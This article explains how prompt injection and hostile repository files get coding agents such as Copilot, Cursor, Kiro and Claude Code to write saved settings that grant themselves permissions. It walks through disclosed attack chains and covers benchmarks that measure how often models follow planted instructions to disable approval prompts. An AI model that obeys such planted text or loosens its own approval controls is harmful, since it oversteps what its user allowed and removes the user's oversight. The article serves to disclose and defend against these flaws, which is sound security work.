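# How prompt injection turns an AI agent's saved settings into permissions, and how to prevent it

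## How can a saved setting act as a permission?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads material and acts through tools such as file editing and shell commands. One common kind is the coding agent. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, the agent's software sends the model the request and some of the project's files. The model replies with an action to take, such as running the tests, and the software carries out the action and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model proposes no further actions. The model only produces text, and the software's settings determine whether the software carries out the action that text proposes, such as deleting a file or making a network request.

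Some saved settings control when an agent must ask its user before carrying out an action. That question is called an approval prompt. A persisted setting is a value saved on disk that the agent reads again when a later session starts. If the setting lets the agent do something without asking again, it is a grant.

Most grants begin as routine approvals. When Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asks whether it may run a shell command, the user can answer "yes, and don't ask again." According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, that answer becomes an allow rule in a settings file inside the project. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that permission to run a shell command lasts for good in that project, permission to edit files ends with the session, and reading files needs no permission. A new session a week later therefore finds the rule and runs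 the command without asking. Because the user's answer is now a line of text on a disk, the new session could well run the command even if something other than the user had written that line.

### Why a model may obey the text it reads

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions that someone other than its user has put in material it reads, such as a web page, a bug report, a comment in source code or the output of a tool. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that addresses the model, and the model may act on it as if the recruiter had written it.

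His title makes a comparison with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Attackers used to get commands into databases by typing them into ordinary form fields. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the outsider's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

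Developers can train a model to prioritize real instructions over text that only looks like instructions, label outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, and some of these methods make injection harder. David C thinks they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and that prompt injection may therefore never go away, whereas SQL injection largely has. That forecast could be wrong, but saved settings help attackers in the meantime, because an injection that almost always fails needs to work only once if it changes a saved setting.

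He advises relying more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model outputs. Permission rules and approval prompts are examples. But their configuration is stored in files, often on the same machine where the agent's job is to edit files.

### What the settings control

The table is based mainly on Claude Code, which Anthropic documents in detail. Other agents have similar settings under other names, and their timing can differ.

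| Persisted setting | Authority it carries | When it takes effect |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Auto-approve mode | The agent acts without approval prompts | From the start of a session if saved as the starting mode; in some agents as soon as the file changes |
| List of allowed commands | The agent runs any command that matches an entry without asking | At the next matching command, even in a session already under way |
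| Hook | The agent's software runs a saved command by itself, without any decision by the model | At a set moment, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call |
| MCP server entry | The agent's software connects to a program that supplies extra tools, and often starts it with a saved command | Usually at the start of a session |
| Endpoint setting | The agent sends its requests and credentials to the saved network address | From the first request after the agent loads the value |
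| Instruction file | None of its own; the text influences what the model tries to do | At the start of every session, or when the model reads files in a subfolder that has its own instruction file |

Claude Code's simplest auto-approve mode skips the approval prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start by default in auto mode, a middle option in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. New users in these sessions therefore no longer get an agent that asks a person before each command, though they can switch to manual mode.

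A list of allowed commands is narrower, though how much narrower depends on whether an entry names one exact command or uses a wildcard to cover a whole family of them. An entry also has no effect until the model proposes a matching command, whereas Claude Code can run a hook without the model proposing anything. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty moments at which a hook can run, including whenever a session begins or resumes. A hook that runs just before a tool call can let the call proceed without a permission prompt, although explicit rules that deny the call or require a prompt still apply.

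An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to outside software. A local server's settings entry contains the command and arguments that run it, according to Anthropic, so the entry is effectively another saved command. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such servers may run with the user's own level of system access, and that users typically install them straight from source repositories with no mandatory review.

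The endpoint setting determines which address the agent connects to. Whoever controls that address receives what the agent sends, including credentials. Unlike the other settings, this one doesn't allow the agent to do anything new on the user's machine.

### Grants and influence

An instruction file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads at the start as standing guidance. A team might use one to ask the model never to push changes to the main branch. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes this text as context, which the model follows more consistently when it is short and specific. A deny rule against pushing to main, however, makes the software refuse the command whatever the model decides. Anthropic says permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model".

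The same division limits an attacker, because a hostile line in an instruction file cannot by itself switch off an approval prompt or add a command to the allowed list. It can still lead the model to propose harmful actions across sessions, and if a broad allow rule already covers those actions, they will run without an approval prompt. The danger of an altered instruction file therefore depends a good deal on the permissions already granted.

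The effect can also outlast its original cause. Li and colleagues study skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them. A skill that rewrites AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md changes the agent's behaviour even in sessions that never load the skill. The paper's taxonomy lists poisoning such memory files and injecting configuration as separate threats, which fits the difference between influencing the model and granting authority directly.

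### User, project and managed settings

Where a setting is stored determines whom it affects. User settings are stored in the user's account and apply to every project on the machine. Project settings are stored in the project's folder and can be copied with it. Managed settings come from an administrator, and the other files can't override them, with a few exceptions.

Teams have good reasons to share project settings. A new colleague who copies the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins as everyone else without configuring anything. Claude Code can also run in the cloud, on a fresh copy of the repository on another machine. There it reads the shared project file if the session covers a single repository, but it never reads the user's personal one. In the VS Code extension, a user can save an approval to the shared project file, which changes the rule for the whole team.

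Any repository can contain agent settings, including one written by a stranger. The usual safeguard is folder trust, in which the user confirms once that an agent may load a folder's settings. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user has trusted the folder, because those rules grant capability. It applies deny rules and rules that require a prompt immediately, because they only restrict the agent. It also ignores its prompt-skipping mode when a project file sets it, though versions before 2.1.257 accepted the mode from any file.

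Claude Code combines the lists of allowed commands from all active settings files instead of letting one list replace another, so a new entry in any file widens what the agent may do. It first checks the rules that deny a command or require the user's approval, so these can still stop a command that a list allows. Administrators can also make managed settings the only source of permission rules.

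### From planted text to standing permission

Put together, these pieces allow a sequence of three steps:

1. An agent reads untrusted text in the course of some other task and follows an instruction in it.
2. The agent writes a persisted setting.
3. A later session reads the setting and treats it as the user's own decision.

Without the last step, this prompt injection would be harmful only during the session. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window (the text the model can read), so ending a session normally removes any hostile text the model picked up. But a changed setting remains, so the command still runs without a permission prompt even if the web page is gone and the user has closed the conversation.

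A permission rule added by prompt injection is also hard to spot later. In Claude Code, an allow rule is a short string that names a tool and what the tool may do, without recording who added it or when. The injected rule looks like any other saved approval, so someone reading the file would have to remember that they never approved it.

A changed setting can also take effect without a new session. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the current session, including edits to permissions and hooks. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* disclosed a flaw in 2025 in which the changed setting took effect immediately.

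### The confused deputy

In computer security, the underlying mistake is called the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Its permission to write in that directory was never meant to cover a user's output.

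Hardy argues that having the compiler check file names would not solve the problem, because users have legitimate reasons to name files in other directories and the list of sensitive files would keep growing. He attributes the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters", with authority from each and no way to specify which authority to use for a given request. His remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it only a capability the user already had.

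An AI agent can be misused in the same way as Hardy's compiler. It can write files because its user can, so an attacker with no access to the machine can plant an instruction for the agent to carry out. The agent's case is worse in two ways. First, Hardy's compiler destroyed some accounting records but gained no power by doing so, whereas an agent that edits its own permissions gains authority. Second, Hardy's remedy requires a program that can keep track of on whose behalf it makes each request. Programmers could rewrite the compiler to do this, but a language model takes in everything as one sequence of tokens and cannot do it reliably. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" for this reason.

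He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A system that applied this rule when the agent read the planted text would block the write. Applying it only in the later session would not help, because the model may have read nothing from the outsider in that session.

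### Three routes into the settings

A hostile setting can get onto the disk in more than one way, and what the attacker needs beforehand differs a good deal.

When an injected agent edits the settings, the attacker needs only text that the agent will read. This case includes all three steps of the sequence, and the defence has to stop the agent's write or make the user confirm it. Embrace The Red says reviewers may overlook agents that can change their own security settings. It adds that developers often run several agents with configuration files in the same project folder, so one agent may overwrite another's.

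An attacker doesn't have to fool a model when the project already contains the settings. Once the user downloads the repository and opens it, the outcome depends on what the agent loads before the user agrees to trust the folder, and on whether the user understood what that agreement covered.

The remaining route is malware that already runs under the user's account and can change the user's files directly, without going through the agent. A rule that stops the agent from editing its own settings doesn't prevent this, and neither does folder trust if the user has already trusted the folder. The attacker can already run code on the machine, but the altered setting can let them keep some of that access after the user removes the malware, because the user keeps running the agent.

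## How have injected instructions made agents loosen their own settings?

In the summer of 2025, security researchers found several coding agents that would give themselves new permissions by following instructions an outsider had planted in text they read. GitHub Copilot and Cursor are the best-documented cases. Both vendors have since patched the flaws, but the attacks are still instructive because each relied on features that a developer could reasonably have asked for.

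### GitHub Copilot

Copilot's agent mode works inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In 2025, Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, noticed that the agent could create and change files in the open project and save them directly to disk without asking. Many other editors first show the developer the proposed changes and wait for approval.

Unapproved edits are not alarming in themselves, because the tool is meant to edit code and developers can undo changes they dislike, usually with version control. Rehberger wanted to know whether any file in the project folder did more than store code. VS Code reads some of its settings from a file there, and that file could turn on an auto-approve mode that let Copilot run shell commands and browse the web without approval prompts. The mode was experimental, but Rehberger found it in an ordinary installation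 without opting in.

In Rehberger's demonstration, a developer asks Copilot about a source file that contains an attacker's instructions. Copilot adds the auto-approve setting to the project's settings file, creating the file if necessary. The setting takes effect immediately, and Copilot runs the attacker's command on the developer's machine. The command only opened a calculator, but Rehberger also showed that the hijacked agent could download malware and connect the machine to a server that controls it remotely. A version with the instructions in invisible characters worked several times but was much less reliable, since models often refused it and VS Code usually shows a warning about such characters.

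Each of the features involved has a good argument behind it:

- Project settings let a team share one configuration.
- An auto-approve mode is handy in a disposable container, where an agent can do little damage.
- Applying a changed setting immediately saves the user a restart.
- Letting the agent edit project files freely spares the developer a prompt for every few lines of code.

An action that needed no approval could switch off approval for everything else. Using version control to revert the settings file does not undo a command that has already run.

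The clearest mistake was letting the agent write to the file that held its own approval switch. Rehberger would go further than moving the switch. Ideally, he writes, the agent could not modify any file until a human had approved the change. That would bring back the frequent approval requests that free editing was meant to avoid. Protecting only the sensitive files would require fewer approvals, but someone has to know which files those are. When Microsoft asked Rehberger whether he had more information, he looked further and found that the agent could also write to the file that defines VS Code's automated tasks and could add MCP servers. Either can lead to code execution.

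Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it in parallel, so it probably wasn't very hard to find. Microsoft fixed it in its security release of 12 August. Neither Rehberger's post nor the public record describes what the fix changed, so it is unclear whether Copilot now asks before editing the settings file, cannot edit it at all, or ignores the auto-approve setting when a project file contains it.

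The public record has other gaps. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the entry, which rates the severity as high, at 7.8 out of 10. The only affected product it lists is Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a different program. The entry classifies the flaw as command injection, a broad category for input that a program wrongly treats as part of a command, and doesn't mention settings or approvals. Anyone searching the catalogue for agents that change their own permissions would probably miss it.

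### Cursor

Cursor is a code editor built for programming with AI. Its agent could also write files in the project without approval, but Cursor made an exception for dotfiles, which are files whose names begin with a dot and which often hold configuration. According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the catalogue entry for CVE-2025-54135, the exception covered only edits to existing dotfiles, so the agent could create new ones without approval.

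That rule makes some sense as protection against accidents, since creating a new file overwrites nothing. But a settings file is dangerous because of what the program does after reading it, and a new file works as well as an old one. The rule therefore gave the least protection in a project where the developer had never set up an MCP server, because the agent could still create the MCP settings file there.

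Cursor also started new MCP servers on its own. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Ofir Abu, 2025) reports that Cursor instantly ran any new entry in its MCP settings file without asking for confirmation. This too is convenient for honest users, because someone who adds a server by hand presumably wants to use it. But the entry contains a command, so an agent that could add an entry without approval could also run a command without it. Aim Labs, the research group where Abu works, found the flaw and named it CurXecute.

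Abu also describes a problem that the catalogue entry leaves out. When the agent suggested an edit to the MCP settings file, Cursor wrote it to disk while the user was still reviewing it. This can be useful for ordinary code, since the developer can run the program to see whether the change works. But Cursor started the new server as soon as the settings edit was on disk, so a user who rejected the suggestion removed the entry only after its command had run.

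Abu's account and the catalogue entry therefore describe somewhat different attacks. In the catalogue entry, the agent creates a new file in the project folder, while in Abu's account it rewrites a file in the user's home folder. Asking for approval before accepting an edit would not have stopped the attack Abu describes, because the command ran before the user answered. Requiring approval for new files would stop the attack in the catalogue entry but not the one Abu describes, unless Cursor also waited for the answer before writing to disk.

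The demonstration used Slack, a workplace chat service. The developer had connected Cursor to Slack through an ordinary MCP server, and the attacker posted a message in a public channel. When Cursor fetched the message, the text led it to "improve" the MCP settings file. The attacker only had to post somewhere the agent would read, and needed no access to the developer's computer or project. Abu points out that the attack would also work through an issue tracker, a customer support inbox or a search engine.

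Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. The catalogue entry followed on 5 August. The accounts all give a severity score of 8.6 but differ on which version was safe. Abu and SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* give 1.3, whereas the catalogue entry lists every version below 1.3.9 as affected, so updating to at least 1.3.9 was the safer choice. As with Copilot, the public accounts do not describe the patch. SecurityWeek attributes the flaw to the lack of an approval step when the agent created a sensitive MCP file, which suggests that Cursor added one. Its article also covers CVE-2025-54136, a related Cursor flaw that let an attacker replace an MCP configuration the user had already approved with a malicious one.

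Much of the difference between the Cursor flaw's score of 8.6 and the Copilot flaw's 7.8 comes from how two organisations classified very similar attacks, so the scores don't show that Cursor's flaw was more dangerous. Both come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which calculates a number from a short list of judgements about the attack. Microsoft classified the Copilot attack as local and requiring some action by the user. The Cursor entry lists its attack as coming over the network and requiring no user action, though as harder to carry out. In both cases, a developer has to be using the agent when it reads the planted text, and that text can come from far away.

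### Amp, Kiro and agents that edit each other's settings

Keeping permissions out of the project folder is an obvious response to the Copilot flaw, but it helps only if the agent can't write to the place where they are stored. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, already kept its list of allowed commands and its MCP servers in the user's own VS Code settings. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes this as typically a good approach, because most agents can write only inside the project. Amp could also write outside it without approval, so an injected instruction could get Amp to add commands to its own allowed list, or to add an MCP server, which Amp then launched immediately. Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days of his report.

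Rehberger found a similar weakness in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes an agent that could write files without approval and kept its list of trusted commands in a project settings file. According to Embrace The Red, AWS fixed this by 5 August 2025 but issued no CVE number, so a count based on the CVE catalogue would omit Kiro.

AWS closed off one Kiro settings file in 2025, but a year later a different file gave attackers much the same access. In July 2026 the security company Intezer (2026) published an attack in which Kiro fetched a web page containing hidden instructions and wrote a malicious entry to the MCP settings in the user's home folder. Kiro automatically reloaded the file and started the server listed in the entry. The user had approved fetching the page, but Kiro never prompted for approval to change the settings.

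An agent that protects all its own files may still be able to change another agent's. Rehberger had warned about this in his Copilot post, and in September 2025 he showed that it worked in practice. In what he called cross-agent privilege escalation, an attacker gets agents on the same machine, such as Copilot and Claude Code, to modify each other's configurations (Willison, 2025). Willison writes that sensible agents had by then restricted changes to their own settings, but that running more than one of them made those settings vulnerable again. In March 2026, Kaplan (2026) found in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that the technique was still effective, even as agents got better at protecting themselves.

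A vendor knows where its own product keeps permissions and can treat those files specially, but its product treats a competitor's settings file like any other text file the developer may want edited. Each vendor's approach is reasonable, yet a developer who installs two well-protected agents can end up less safe than with either one alone.

### How many agents had writable permissions?

Individual disclosures don't show how common a flaw is, because researchers choose their targets and publish their successes. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at KAIST, a university in South Korea, instead examined a fixed set of eight widely used coding agents. Four were VS Code extensions and four were built into their own editors. The researchers withheld the products' names because they were still reporting problems to the vendors.

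They gave the agents prompts designed to trigger their tools, intercepted the traffic between the agents and their models, and monitored changes to the configuration on disk. They read the source code where it was public and reverse-engineered most of the rest. This let them trace an attack from where an outsider's text could enter, to which tools the agent would then run without asking, to what those tools could reach.

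The study reports 15 security issues. Lee and colleagues managed to run arbitrary commands on five of the eight agents, and with four they could steal files from anywhere on the machine. They counted an attack only if a malicious prompt, assumed to arrive through web content, succeeded without approval or any other interaction from the user. The paper gives no success rates, so a working attack shows that the agent's software allows the sequence of actions, but not how often a model will carry out the actions.

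Only two of the paper's 15 issues involve saved settings. One agent kept its approval switch in a project settings file that it could overwrite. Another could overwrite the project file that stored the commands for starting its MCP servers. The paper therefore doesn't support reading "five of eight" as the number of agents that could rewrite their own permissions.

These two agents are probably Copilot and Cursor, which closely match the paper's descriptions. The agent with the writable approval switch is a VS Code extension, the one with the writable MCP file has its own editor, and the paper lists both issues as duplicates, meaning someone had already reported them. If the agents are Copilot and Cursor, *Takedown* independently confirms the two flaws but adds no new products to the list, and most of the agents known to have been able to loosen their own settings in 2025 come from Rehberger's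 and Aim Labs' disclosures.

The other routes to running commands did not involve changing settings. One agent had user approval switched off by default. Another let the model set, in each tool request, whether the user had to approve it, so an attacker who could influence the model could also influence that choice. Others checked commands incorrectly and let forbidden ones through. Protecting settings files would not have blocked any of these routes.

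Vendors dismissed some of Lee and colleagues' vulnerability reports as intended behaviour, largely because the user had started the chain of events, for instance by asking the agent to look something up. The researchers reply that searching the web and downloading a repository are ordinary things to do. They seem to be right, at least about changes to settings. It would be strange to interpret a developer's request to read a page as permission to turn off approval prompts.

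The paper also reports that all eight agents read instruction files from the project folder, and that seven added the contents to the model's context without telling the user.

### How often do models go along with it?

An attack on the settings works only if the model follows the planted instruction and the software lets the change through. *Takedown* is mainly about the software, while *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, July 2026) is a benchmark that measures both together. It tests agents by having a developer give them a GitHub issue (a bug report or request attached to a software project) that contains malicious instructions. The tests used three agents (Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop) with three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6). They found that 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard in both the model and the agent's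 software.

That figure covers much more than settings. The benchmark contains four kinds of attack, and Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, an article written for users of OpenAI's coding agent, gives the rate for each:

- 96.6% for getting the agent to install a fabricated software package
- 84.7% for getting it to change configuration so as to disable approval prompts
- 59.8% for creating hidden scripts that contact the attacker
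- 24.9% for writing programs that exhaust the computer's resources

So the benchmark's overall rate understates how often the attacks on configuration worked. A run counted as a success when the agent carried out the unsafe action.

The unsafe action here was a file edit, mainly to instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, although Vaughan also mentions a file that stores hooks. Editing an instruction file does not by itself switch off Claude Code's approval prompts, so the 84.7% measures how often agents agreed to write text meant to weaken their own controls, not how often an attacker gained more permissions. It does suggest that the models seldom resisted this kind of request, and a model that will edit an instruction file this way might well edit a settings file too, if the software allowed it.

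The models differed widely. Sonnet 4.6 refused every attempt to create hidden scripts or exhaust resources but still made 69.4% of the configuration changes. If it behaved the same way in both agents that ran it, the overall figure implies a rate of roughly 92% for the two OpenAI models. Sonnet 4.6 was apparently good at recognising actions that look destructive, but made the configuration changes because they looked like small, harmless edits to a text file.

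The choice of agent seems to have made no difference. Another article by Vaughan gives overall attack success rates of 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code, but the differences seem to come from the models each agent ran. Although his two articles disagree about which models those were, the rates match exactly if Codex Desktop ran the two OpenAI models, Cursor ran all three and Claude Code ran only Sonnet 4.6, with each model scoring the same in every agent. Claude Code's lower rate is then Sonnet 4.6's rate, which Cursor matched when it ran the same model.

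The failed attacks support the same conclusion. Of the 1,400 runs that failed, the model refused outright in 82.9%, and in the other 17.1% it treated the source of the text as untrustworthy, mostly when instructions were hidden in image descriptions. The agents' own software blocked none. Singh and colleagues likewise conclude that rejection came almost entirely from the models. These results came a year after the Copilot and Cursor patches, but those patches concerned files that grant authority directly. Developers often want an agent to help write an instruction file, so a blanket ban on agents editing those files would be harder to defend.

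The percentages are less reliable than 4,176 runs would suggest. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* says that all 696 malicious issues are based on six real ones from two Python projects, and that the researchers used a single task prompt. Many of the variants differed only in language, capitalisation, font size or the position of the malicious text. Vaughan reports that these changes had no measurable effect on the results, so running the same attack in English and French, for example, doesn't amount to two independent tests. The models tested are also old. Vaughan notes that the study came before GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced.

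### When no one has planted an instruction

In *Runaway Reaction*, an experiment from October 2026, Zhou, Yang and colleagues asked whether two agent skills that are harmless separately can do harm together. The experiment involved changes to an agent's configuration but hardly any prompt injection. They collected 4,000 public skills and defined eight harmful outcomes, including one they call "Agent Config Hijack". For each outcome, they picked 70 pairs in which neither skill had all the necessary abilities but the two together did.

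The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, running in a sandbox with either DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GPT-4o-mini as its model. The researchers first ran the skills as they had found them. If nothing harmful happened, they revised the skills' instructions in up to five rounds, keeping only versions that still passed a security scanner. An attack counted as successful when the harmful effect showed up in the sandbox, regardless of what the agent claimed to have done.

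The table compares the results for configuration changes with the overall rates in both studies. The rates for *Runaway Reaction* come from the condition in which the user's request substantially helped the agent connect the two skills.

| Test | Model | All attacks | Configuration changes |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| *IssueTrojanBench*, from Vaughan | All three models | 66.5% | 84.7% |
| *IssueTrojanBench*, from Vaughan | Sonnet 4.6 | 41.1% | 69.4% |
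| Zhou and colleagues, skills as found | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.9% | 32.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, both skills revised | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues, skills as found | GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, both skills revised | GPT-4o-mini | 32.1% | 31.4% |

The two studies' rates aren't comparable, because in *Runaway Reaction* the user's own request prompted much of what the agent did. For the configuration attack, that request told the agent to merge improvements into its configuration and apply them. A configuration change is therefore expected, and what matters is what else it includes. The attacker in this study can also supply the request, which someone who leaves a comment in a bug report cannot do.

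In a stricter and more informative test, the user asked the agent only to review its configuration and propose comments that a person could add later. The attack still succeeded in 21.4% of cases with the skills as found and in 55.7% after the researchers revised both skills. With randomly chosen pairs, the rates were 4.3% and 5.7%, so most of the effect depended on choosing skills that fit together. Zhou and colleagues describe success under such harmless requests as low, which seems inconsistent with the 55.7% in their own table.

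The study's idea of a hijacked configuration is also broader than a loosened permission. Its prompts mention the agent's standing instructions, tool policies and MCP entries, and the results don't separate them. An agent that rewrote its standing instructions and one that gave itself a new tool would both count towards the 55.7%.

Even so, the runs with unmodified skills add evidence that the 2025 disclosures could not, because nobody had written a hostile instruction into those skills. At least 98% of the skills used for the configuration attack passed each of the three security scanners the researchers tried. After revision, between 93% and 99% still passed, depending on the scanner. A filter for malicious text would have had almost nothing to find, while a check on configuration changes would at least have had a change to examine.

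## What can a project's settings do before the user has agreed to them?

The attacks on Copilot and Cursor depended on a model following planted text. When a project arrives with hostile settings already in its folder, the attacker needs no prompt injection, because the agent's software reads the settings without involving the model. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. The two researchers work at the security company Check Point and published their findings on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed all three flaws.

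Each flaw involves the settings file that Claude Code reads from a project's folder. Anyone who can commit to the repository can edit that file, and everyone who clones (copies) the repository receives it. An attacker could slip the file into a pull request, publish a useful-looking project that contains it, or use a colleague's compromised account. Donenfeld and Vanunu think reviewers rarely examine such files closely because developers see them as metadata rather than code.

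### Hooks and a vague question

Donenfeld and Vanunu began investigating soon after Anthropic added hooks to Claude Code. They gave a test project a hook that opened a calculator at the start of a session, then started Claude Code in the folder. A dialog appeared for them to confirm that they trusted the files there. It included the text that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They took this to mean that another prompt would follow, as happens when the model proposes a shell command. They chose to proceed, and the calculator opened at once.

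Claude Code did ask the user before it ran the hook. But according to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, the warning didn't explain that accepting would let Claude Code execute files without further confirmation. Anthropic made the warning clearer, but a project's hooks could still run after one acceptance.

A later redesign can undo such a fix. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* found that Claude Code's dialog used to warn about a project's MCP servers and offer a way to opt out, but Anthropic removed the warning in version 2.1. All four command-line agents in the report (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI) started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* adds that the dialog's default answer is usually yes, so pressing Enter is enough. On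 servers that build and test software unattended, the attack worked without any keypress.

Asking for approval only once has some merit when a team shares its settings, but people often open a stranger's project in an agent to find out whether it is any good. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines code that runs after the user has trusted a project but before they have typed anything, so some of the code may already have run when they ask what it does. It gives take-home job interviews and a new vendor's sample application as examples of how such projects arrive.

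### A project that approved its own servers

Users now saw a new warning that a project's MCP servers might execute commands. This made Donenfeld and Vanunu's next attack harder, so they looked for a way to start a server without anyone's consent.

Claude Code had settings that approved a project's MCP servers in advance, either all of them or by name, so that new team members didn't have to approve each one by hand. But Claude Code also accepted these settings from the project's own file, so whoever supplied a server could approve it too. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tried this with a server set to open the calculator, the calculator appeared on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it.

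This flaw, CVE-2025-59536, was worse for a careful user than the one involving hooks, because Claude Code started servers defined in the project's settings before the user could read the dialog and decline. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's advisory, which attributes the flaw to a bug in the dialog's implementation and notes that exploiting it required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. After the fix, Claude Code waited for the user's approval before starting these servers.

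### Why an endpoint setting is a grant

The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, involved the setting for where Claude Code sends its requests. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes this setting as a way to route requests through a proxy or gateway, which a company might well want for monitoring its developers' usage.

Donenfeld and Vanunu pointed the setting at a proxy on their own machine to watch the traffic. Several requests arrived before they had responded to the trust dialog. The requests appeared to contain the names of files in the repository and recent commit messages (the notes developers write when they save a change). Every request also included the researchers' full API key, the secret that identifies a customer's account to Anthropic. If the project's settings had contained an attacker's address, the attacker would have received all of this, whatever the user then answered.

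A saved network address acts as a permission, even though it doesn't look like one. In session after session, the agent sends its credentials to that address, along with whatever code and conversation the model needs to see, without checking whether the recipient is acceptable.

An agent's software treats any action in the text it receives from the saved endpoint as the model's proposal. An attacker who controls the endpoint can therefore write proposals directly, without going through a model that might refuse. Approval prompts and deny rules still apply, so the endpoint setting alone doesn't let every command run, but a command the user has already allowed would run without a prompt. Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated stealing the key and did not report forging replies.

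#### What the stolen key could reach

A thief can use a stolen API key to run up charges on someone else's account. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that the key could also expose other people's files. In Anthropic's developer console, keys in the same workspace share stored files, because each file belongs to the workspace and not to the key that uploaded it. Anthropic didn't let users download files they had uploaded, but the researchers got around this restriction and obtained an identical copy of an uploaded file.

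They concluded that a thief with one developer's key could read and delete files that anyone on the team had uploaded. The thief could also add files, fill the workspace's 100 GB of storage, or use up the account's credit so that the service stopped. The harm depends on what the workspace holds. A lone developer with an empty workspace would mostly lose money, but a team that kept client documents there could lose far more than the contents of a single laptop.

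The severity scores give a different impression:

| Flaw in Claude Code | Reported | Fixed | First fixed version | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Hooks ran after a dialog that didn't mention them (no CVE number) | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 1.0.87 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| MCP servers started before the user answered (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 1.0.111 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
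| Requests with the API key left before the user answered (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2.0.65 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

The dates come from Donenfeld and Vanunu. The scores use two versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The version 4.0 scores for the two flaws with CVE numbers come from the US government's vulnerability database, in NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) and NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*. The news site The Hacker News reports a score of 8.7 for the hooks flaw without naming the version, which is presumably also 4.0. The older version's scores come from GitLab's copies of the advisories, including GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026).

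The endpoint flaw's lower score makes sense for the developer's machine, because a leaked key doesn't let anyone run commands on it. But the detailed rating in NVD also records no effect on other systems. Access to shared files in an online workspace looks very much like such an effect, so the score of 5.3 probably understates the risk to a team.

The last fix date in the table is doubtful. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry reports that Anthropic had patched related flaws, found by the security company Sonar, in version 2.0.71 by 16 December 2025. Version 2.0.65, which contained the endpoint fix, should have come out before that, so most users probably had the fix before 28 December.

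Anthropic fixed the endpoint flaw by holding back all network requests until the user accepts the trust dialog. This protects a user who declines, but if the user accepts, Claude Code may still use an address set by the project. Anthropic states that a value in a settings file replaces one from the user's shell (the command-line session where they start the agent), with a few exceptions. A company that requires its own gateway is therefore safer if an administrator sets the address in managed settings, which a project can't override, than if each developer sets it.

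### Settings first, consent afterwards

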